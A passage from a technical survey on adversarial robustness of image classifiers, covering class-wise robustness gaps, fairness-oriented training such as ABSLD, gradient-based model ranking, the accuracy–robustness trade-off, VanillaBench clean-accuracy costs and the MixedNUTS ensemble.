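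$$g = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,\max\Big(p_y - \max_{j\neq y} p_j,\; 0\Big)$$

The score runs from 0 to about 1.25, and Shah and colleagues treat it as a guaranteed lower bound on the $\ell_2$ change needed to fool the model. They average it within each class. For all five models, the best and worst classes differed by 1.13 to 1.23, close to the maximum possible. Two models had a class that averaged 0.000.

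A picture scores zero if the model mislabels it before any attack, so a class average of zero means that the model gets essentially every unattacked picture in that class wrong. These scores are therefore not robust accuracies. The near-maximum gaps show that some classes fare extremely badly, but not how much of the damage comes from attacks.

Shah and colleagues also conclude that more robust models treat classes less equally. The gap between the best and worst class is indeed larger for the most robust of the five ImageNet models (1.231) than for the least robust (1.126). But the worst class scores at or near zero in all five, so the gap mostly reflects the best class's score.

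Their other measure, the Gini coefficient, is zero when all classes score the same. It falls from 0.454 for the least robust model to 0.299 for the most robust, which points to the opposite conclusion. It seems the better guide here because it takes all 1,000 classes into account, not just two.

### Evening out the classes

Several training methods are designed to protect the weakest classes. Most give those classes more weight in the loss or train them against larger perturbations. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared such methods in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

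The ABSLD method trains a small network to match the probabilities that a larger robust network assigns to each label. It sharpens these target probabilities for classes where the small network makes more errors, which pushes the network harder to classify them correctly. It smooths the target probabilities for easier classes.

| Training method | Average robust accuracy | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
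| Standard adversarial training | 46.44% | 16.80% |
| WAT, which targets the worst class | 45.97% | 29.50% |
| RSLAD, imitation without class adjustment | 51.25% | 25.50% |
| ABSLD | 50.25% | 31.00% |

WAT's average is slightly lower than that of standard adversarial training, but its worst class is 12.7 points better, an improvement that a comparison of averages would not show.

ABSLD improves the worst class by 14.2 points over standard adversarial training, but much of that comes from imitating a larger network. RSLAD is the fairer comparison because it also imitates one. Compared with RSLAD, ABSLD's class adjustment raises worst-class accuracy by 5.5 points and lowers average accuracy by one point. In a separate test without a larger network to imitate, adjusting the labels by class raised worst-class accuracy from 18.0% to 25.7%, again lowering average accuracy by about one point.

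The weakest class can improve a good deal with little harm to the others, but even with ABSLD, the model misclassifies 69% of the attacked pictures in its weakest class, compared with 50% overall.

The results for CIFAR-100 are less encouraging. Because each of its 100 classes has only 100 test images, Zhao and colleagues averaged over the worst tenth of the classes instead of reporting the single worst one. Accuracy on these classes was 2.30% with standard adversarial training and 5.60% with ABSLD, compared with 21.78% and 25.39% across all classes. Although ABSLD more than doubled accuracy on the worst classes, attacks still succeed on nearly all of their images.

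These gains may not carry over to ImageNet, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100, many of them nearly alike. Measuring the weakest classes would also require far more than 50 test images per class.

### Ranking models without attacking them

Wang and colleagues argue against equating robustness with accuracy under one attack protocol. A protocol fixes a norm and a budget in advance, while a deployed system may face changes that nobody anticipated. They propose a complementary measure, structural gradient alignment, based on the idea that robust models are most sensitive to the parts of an image that contain its visible structure.

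The measure works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for a picture, using the model's own answer as the label if the correct one is unknown.
2. Keep only the gradient's signs (sometimes only for its larger values), so that its overall scale matters less.
3. Find the edges in both the picture and the gradient, which gives two black-and-white maps.
4. Measure how well the maps match, and average the result over a few pictures.

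One way to measure the match is the Dice coefficient, $2|A\cap B|/(|A|+|B|)$, where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of marked pixels. If each map marks 10,000 pixels and they share 3,000, the score is 0.3.

Wang and colleagues tested the measure on 38 systems, including ordinary classifiers and vision-language models, using only ten unlabelled public images at a time. On average, it ranked 83.72% of model pairs in the same order as PGD did, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Ranking 14 classifiers took 18 seconds, whereas AutoAttack takes hours on a single large model.

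That makes it useful for deciding which models to test first, and Wang and colleagues propose using it before full testing. It cannot replace an attack, because it gets about one pair in six wrong and doesn't estimate how many pictures a model will misclassify. A defence that distorts gradients could presumably distort the score too.

Wang and colleagues judge the measure by how well it agrees with attack-based rankings, the kind of test it is meant to supplement. They acknowledge that the general theoretical link between alignment and robustness is still an open question. Nobody yet knows whether the measure predicts robustness to unanticipated changes, which would be the main reason to prefer it.

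Their data also suggest that the choice of protocol has little effect on rankings, at least within a single norm. Among the 14 classifiers, 50-step PGD at 8/255 and AutoAttack at 4/255 gave the same order for 88 of the 91 pairs (96.7%). The protocol has a much larger effect on the accuracy figures. Agreement between two $\ell_\infty$ attacks is weak evidence about rankings under other norms.

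## The accuracy cost on unattacked images

Defended ImageNet models usually mislabel more unattacked images than undefended ones do. The 30 RobustBench models that Bunzel examined are on average 8.52 percentage points less accurate on these images than undefended networks with the same architecture. If every mistake does equal harm, a typical defended model is more accurate overall only when attackers tamper with more than about 15% of all images.

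Researchers disagree about whether this cost is unavoidable or just a weakness of current training methods.

### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that the features that make a classifier accurate can differ from those that make it robust. Their example is an artificial task with two labels, +1 and −1, and two kinds of feature:

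- One strong feature equals the correct label 95% of the time. Its value is always +1 or −1, so a small change can't reverse it.
- Many weak features each lean very slightly towards the correct label. Any one of them is nearly useless, but their average is right more than 99% of the time.

Suppose there are 10,000 independent weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean 0.03 from zero, on the side of the correct label. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves each mean to 0.03 on the wrong side. The average of the weak features, which was right 99.9% of the time, is now wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature only shrinks from 1 to 0.94, so it is still right 95% of the time.

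No classifier can maximize both ordinary and robust accuracy, because the strong feature and the average sometimes disagree. Without an attack, they disagree on about 5% of inputs, and the average is right. Under attack, they disagree on about 95%, and the strong feature is right. The classifier can't distinguish the two situations, so for each point of ordinary accuracy it gains by following the average, it loses 19 points of robust accuracy (95/5).

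In general, if the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and the classifier's ordinary error is at most $\delta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% can have at most 19%. More training data doesn't raise these limits, because they come from the task itself. On real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy when training images were scarce, especially for handwritten digits, but reduced it once there were plenty.

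*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in this task doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. The shifted weak features together point so strongly to the other label that anyone unaware of the attack would reasonably choose it. By contrast, a photograph of a golden retriever still shows a golden retriever after a change of 4/255.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real image classes, unlike those in the artificial task, don't overlap. They measured the distance between pictures from different classes in four datasets, including a subset of ImageNet classes. Apart from a few duplicates and very noisy pictures, the closest pair in that subset differed by 0.18, or about 46/255, in at least one pixel value. If classes are at least $2r$ apart, a picture changed by less than $r$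 is still closer to its own class than to any other. A classifier that picks the closest class would then be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust within that budget. For a budget of 4/255, a separation of just over 8/255 would be enough.

When classes are well separated, a classifier that is both accurate and robust provably exists, but the proof gives no method for learning one from a finite set of images. Pixel distance is also a poor guide to how hard the task is, since two photographs of the same dog can be as far apart as photographs of a dog and a cat. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for the remaining accuracy loss. They found that robust networks did much better on their training images than on new ones, and that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed this gap for two of the methods.

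I think neither side has settled whether a trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable on ImageNet. It is unavoidable in the artificial task, but the separation argument shows that this does not hold for every task.

### Splitting robust error in two

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who broke the ensemble defence, split robust error into two parts:

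$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of images that the model gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that is within the budget $\epsilon$ of an input it would classify differently. With clean accuracy $c$ and robust accuracy $r$, natural error is $1-c$ and boundary error is $c-r$, which add up to the robust error, $1-r$. For the adversarially trained Swin-L, the measured robust error is 40.4%, made up of 21.1% natural error and 19.4% boundary error (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding).

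Reducing a classifier's error on unattacked inputs (natural error) can increase its error under attack (robust error). Zhang and colleagues give the example of a line divided into stripes of width $\epsilon$, with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error, but an attacker can always push an input into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label has a natural error of 50%, but its robust error is also only 50%.

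Their training method, TRADES, penalises the two parts separately. For labels of +1 and −1, it minimises the average of

$$\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big) + \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \phi\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model's score, whose sign gives the label, and $\phi$ is a loss that is small when its input is large and positive. The first term favours correct answers on ordinary images, and the second favours answers that stay the same when an attacker alters the image. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on ordinary accuracy.

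### Changing the definition

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) traces part of the conflict between robustness and accuracy to the usual training objective. It pushes the model to give the same probabilities for every perturbation within the budget, which is stricter than requiring the same label.

Suppose the true chance that a blurry picture shows a dog is 90%, and for a slightly altered version it is 80%. A perfect model would output 90% and 80%. The usual objective sets the target at 90% for both, so it penalises the perfect model. Pang et al. propose comparing the model's output for each altered picture with the true probabilities for that altered picture. The perfect model then has zero error, and robustness no longer conflicts with accuracy in principle.

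Nobody knows the true probabilities for real photographs, so Pang and colleagues derived bounds that let them keep the usual set-up but measure difference with squared error instead. They then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using TRADES with squared error and a cap on the loss. Clean accuracy rose from 81.47% to 83.75%, and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose from 49.14% to 49.57%. With a larger network and a million generated training images, reducing the weight on the robustness term from 6 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 86.64% to 89.28% and lowered robust accuracy by 0.65 points.

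So a better objective can greatly reduce the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, at least on small images. The new definition doesn't change the test, because robust accuracy depends only on labels, and Pang and colleagues make the usual assumption that the correct label stays the same within the perturbation budget. They also acknowledge that a trade-off remains in practice when training data is limited.

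### VanillaBench's measurements

Bunzel's VanillaBench, from July 2026, gives these gaps in clean accuracy for the 30 ImageNet models, in percentage points:

| Undefended reference | Its clean accuracy | Mean gap | Largest loss | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 83.12% (median) | −8.52 | −20.51 | +0.39 |
| Median published model | 82.60% | −9.48 | −29.68 | −1.12 |
| Median of the ten best | 89.85% | −16.73 | −36.93 | −8.37 |
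| Best published model | 91.00% | −17.88 | −38.08 | −9.52 |

(These figures come from the paper's tables. Two captions give an undefended reference of 93.58%, which is higher than the best model in the tables.)

The +0.39 almost certainly comes from comparing the undefended ResNet-50, one of the 30 models, with itself. That model scores 76.52% on RobustBench's 5,000 images and 76.13% on the full validation set, a difference of 0.39 points. Removing it raises the mean loss from 8.52 to 8.83 points, and none of the 29 defended models matches the accuracy of its undefended counterpart.

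The largest loss, 20.51 points, is most likely that of the ResNet-50 that researchers trained with single-step attacks in 2020. The loss also depends on the dataset. With the same kind of matching, it averages 7.59 points for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 17.47 for CIFAR-100.

A defended model and an undefended one can share an architecture but differ in training. For networks in the torchvision library, Bunzel uses the weights from the original training recipe, even where the library has newer weights from a better one. Many defended models use modern recipes, so the comparison can understate the accuracy lost to defence. Reznik and colleagues note that the defended models' recipes also differ from one another.

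The training recipe can affect clean accuracy as much as the defence does. Singh and colleagues raised the clean accuracy of two small defended networks by 8.5 and 9.7 points through better training, about the size of VanillaBench's average gap. The best way to isolate the defence's effect would be to train each network twice with the same data, schedule and augmentation, once with attacks and once without.

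Some architecture matches are also approximate. For networks with a convolutional stem, Bunzel uses the closest standard version, and MixedNUTS has no single counterpart because it contains two networks.

### How far the cost has fallen

The average defended model has become much more accurate on ordinary images:

| Year | Mean clean accuracy of defended models | Best undefended model so far | Gap |
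|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 62.56% | 87.54% | 25.0 points |
| 2020 | 60.25% | 90.20% | 30.0 points |
| 2022 | 72.64% | 91.00% | 18.4 points |
| 2023 | 75.88% | 91.00% | 15.1 points |
| 2024 | 77.35% | 91.00% | 13.7 points |

Better architectures explain part of this, since the early entries were ResNets that would have trailed the best models without any defence.

The largest AdvXL models reach 83.9% clean accuracy, 1.3 points above the median undefended model and 7.1 below the best. But undefended models also benefit from web-scale data. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* doesn't include an undefended model with the same architecture and data, so how much accuracy is lost to the defence itself at that scale is unknown.

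The same paper shows the trade-off at a fixed scale. When a ViT-B's final training stage used one attack step per image, the model had 75.0% accuracy on unattacked images and 50.6% under PGD. With three steps, accuracy on unattacked images fell 2.0 points to 73.0%, while accuracy under PGD rose 1.9 points to 52.5%.

*Double Visual Defense* (2025) continues this approach with ΔCLIP, also adversarially trained on DataComp-1B. In early experiments, training the model to write captions as well as match them to images improved both clean performance and robustness. Training the largest version took about a week on a pod of Google's TPU v4 chips.

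### When a defended model is more accurate overall

If attackers alter a share $q$ of all pictures, the defended model's overall accuracy is $(1-q)c + qr$ and the undefended model's is $(1-q)u + qv$. The defended model comes out ahead when $q$ exceeds the break-even point given earlier, $(u-c)/((u-c)+(r-v))$. With VanillaBench's mean cost of 8.52 points, mean robust accuracy of 46.69% and $v$ near zero, the threshold is

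$$\frac{8.52}{8.52+46.69} \approx 15.4\%$$

Excluding the undefended ResNet-50 from both averages barely changes it.

If 500 out of 10,000 images were attacked, the average defended model would classify about 7,180 correctly and its undefended counterpart about 7,756. If 2,000 were attacked, the defended model would do better, with about 6,783 correct compared with about 6,531.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

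- Every mistake does the same harm.
- Attackers use strong white-box attacks at 4/255. If they had only transferred attacks, the defence's advantage would be smaller. Using the 27-point advantage that Fenaux and colleagues' averages give against undefended surrogates, the threshold would rise to about 24%.
- Attackers don't choose pictures that are easier to attack than average.
- The share of attacked pictures doesn't depend on whether the model has a defence.

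The first assumption is often wrong. A random mistake in a photo library is a nuisance, while someone who defeats a filter for illegal images has chosen the mistake because it is useful to them. If a mistake on an attacked picture does $w$ times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold becomes

$$q > \frac{u-c}{(u-c)+w(r-v)}$$

| Undefended model | Clean accuracy lost | Threshold, equal harm | Threshold, ten times the harm |
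|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 8.52 points | 15.4% | 1.8% |
| Median published model | 9.48 points | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Best published model | 17.88 points | 27.7% | 3.7% |

If one image in a thousand is attacked, the average defended model is worth using only when a mistake on an attacked image is at least about 180 times as harmful as a mistake on an unattacked one.

Even then, the formula can overstate the benefit, because a white-box attacker who needs only one success can test several pictures in private and submit one that works. A model with 46.69% robust accuracy has only about a 2% chance of withstanding attacks on all of five unrelated pictures. Robust accuracy is a better guide when the attacker has to use a particular picture.

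### Mixing a defended and an undefended model

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, observe that organisations rarely deploy robust models, and suggest that the loss of ordinary accuracy is one reason. Their method recovers some of it by running a defended and an undefended classifier on the same picture and mixing their probabilities:

$$p_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{undefended}} + \alpha\,p_{\text{defended}}, \qquad \alpha \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

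This works because defended models tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Undefended models can be extremely confident in a wrong answer under attack, so MixedNUTS ignores their confidence and assigns probability 1 to the class they predict.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.6$ and the undefended model votes for "Labrador". If the defended model gives "golden retriever" 90% and "Labrador" 5%, the mixture gives them 54% and 43%, so the defended model's answer wins. If the defended model is less confident and gives them 50% and 40%, the mixture gives them 30% and 64%, so the undefended model's answer wins. The undefended model can therefore correct many of the defended model's low-confidence mistakes on ordinary images, and the defended model's confident answers can outweigh its vote under attack.

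MixedNUTS also widens the gap between high-confidence and low-confidence answers by transforming the defended model's logits. The transformation has three adjustable numbers, and neither network needs retraining. Choosing these numbers for ImageNet requires attacking 1,000 images, which took almost three hours on one GPU, and then running a search that took under ten seconds on a laptop.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Computation per image |
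|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2-L, undefended | 86.18% | 0.00% | 68.8 GFLOPs |
| Swin-L, defended | 78.92% | 59.56% | 68.1 GFLOPs |
| MixedNUTS, combining both | 81.48% | 58.50% | 136.9 GFLOPs |

Compared with the Swin-L, MixedNUTS gains 2.56 points of accuracy on unattacked images and loses 1.06 points under attack. It closes about a third of the 7.26-point gap between the two original models and takes twice the computation.

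Bai and colleagues also report the changes in relative terms, as a 12.14% reduction in clean error and a 2.62% increase in robust error. The gain looks 4.6 times as large as the loss in these terms, but it is 2.4 times as large when measured in images. Out of 5,000 images, 128 more are classified correctly without an attack and 53 fewer under attack. The trade-off is much better on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy rises by 7.86 points and robust accuracy falls by 0.87 points.

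Turning the undefended model's output into a simple vote removes its gradient, so an ordinary attack could make MixedNUTS look more robust than it is. Its designers therefore computed gradients through a smooth substitute. On CIFAR-100, an attack that didn't also bypass the logit transformation left 42.97% accuracy, and Square Attack then broke 12 images that the gradient-based attacks had missed. With the bypass, accuracy fell to 41.80% and Square Attack broke no more images. This is good evidence that the adapted attack works, though the designers were testing their own defence.

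The break-even formula is a rough guide to choosing among the three ImageNet models. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the undefended ConvNeXt V2-L is the most accurate overall when attackers alter less than about 7% of images, MixedNUTS is between about 7% and 71%, and the defended Swin-L is above that. If mistakes under attack are ten times as harmful as other mistakes, MixedNUTS becomes the best choice once attackers alter about 0.8% of images, and the Swin-L once they alter about 19%.
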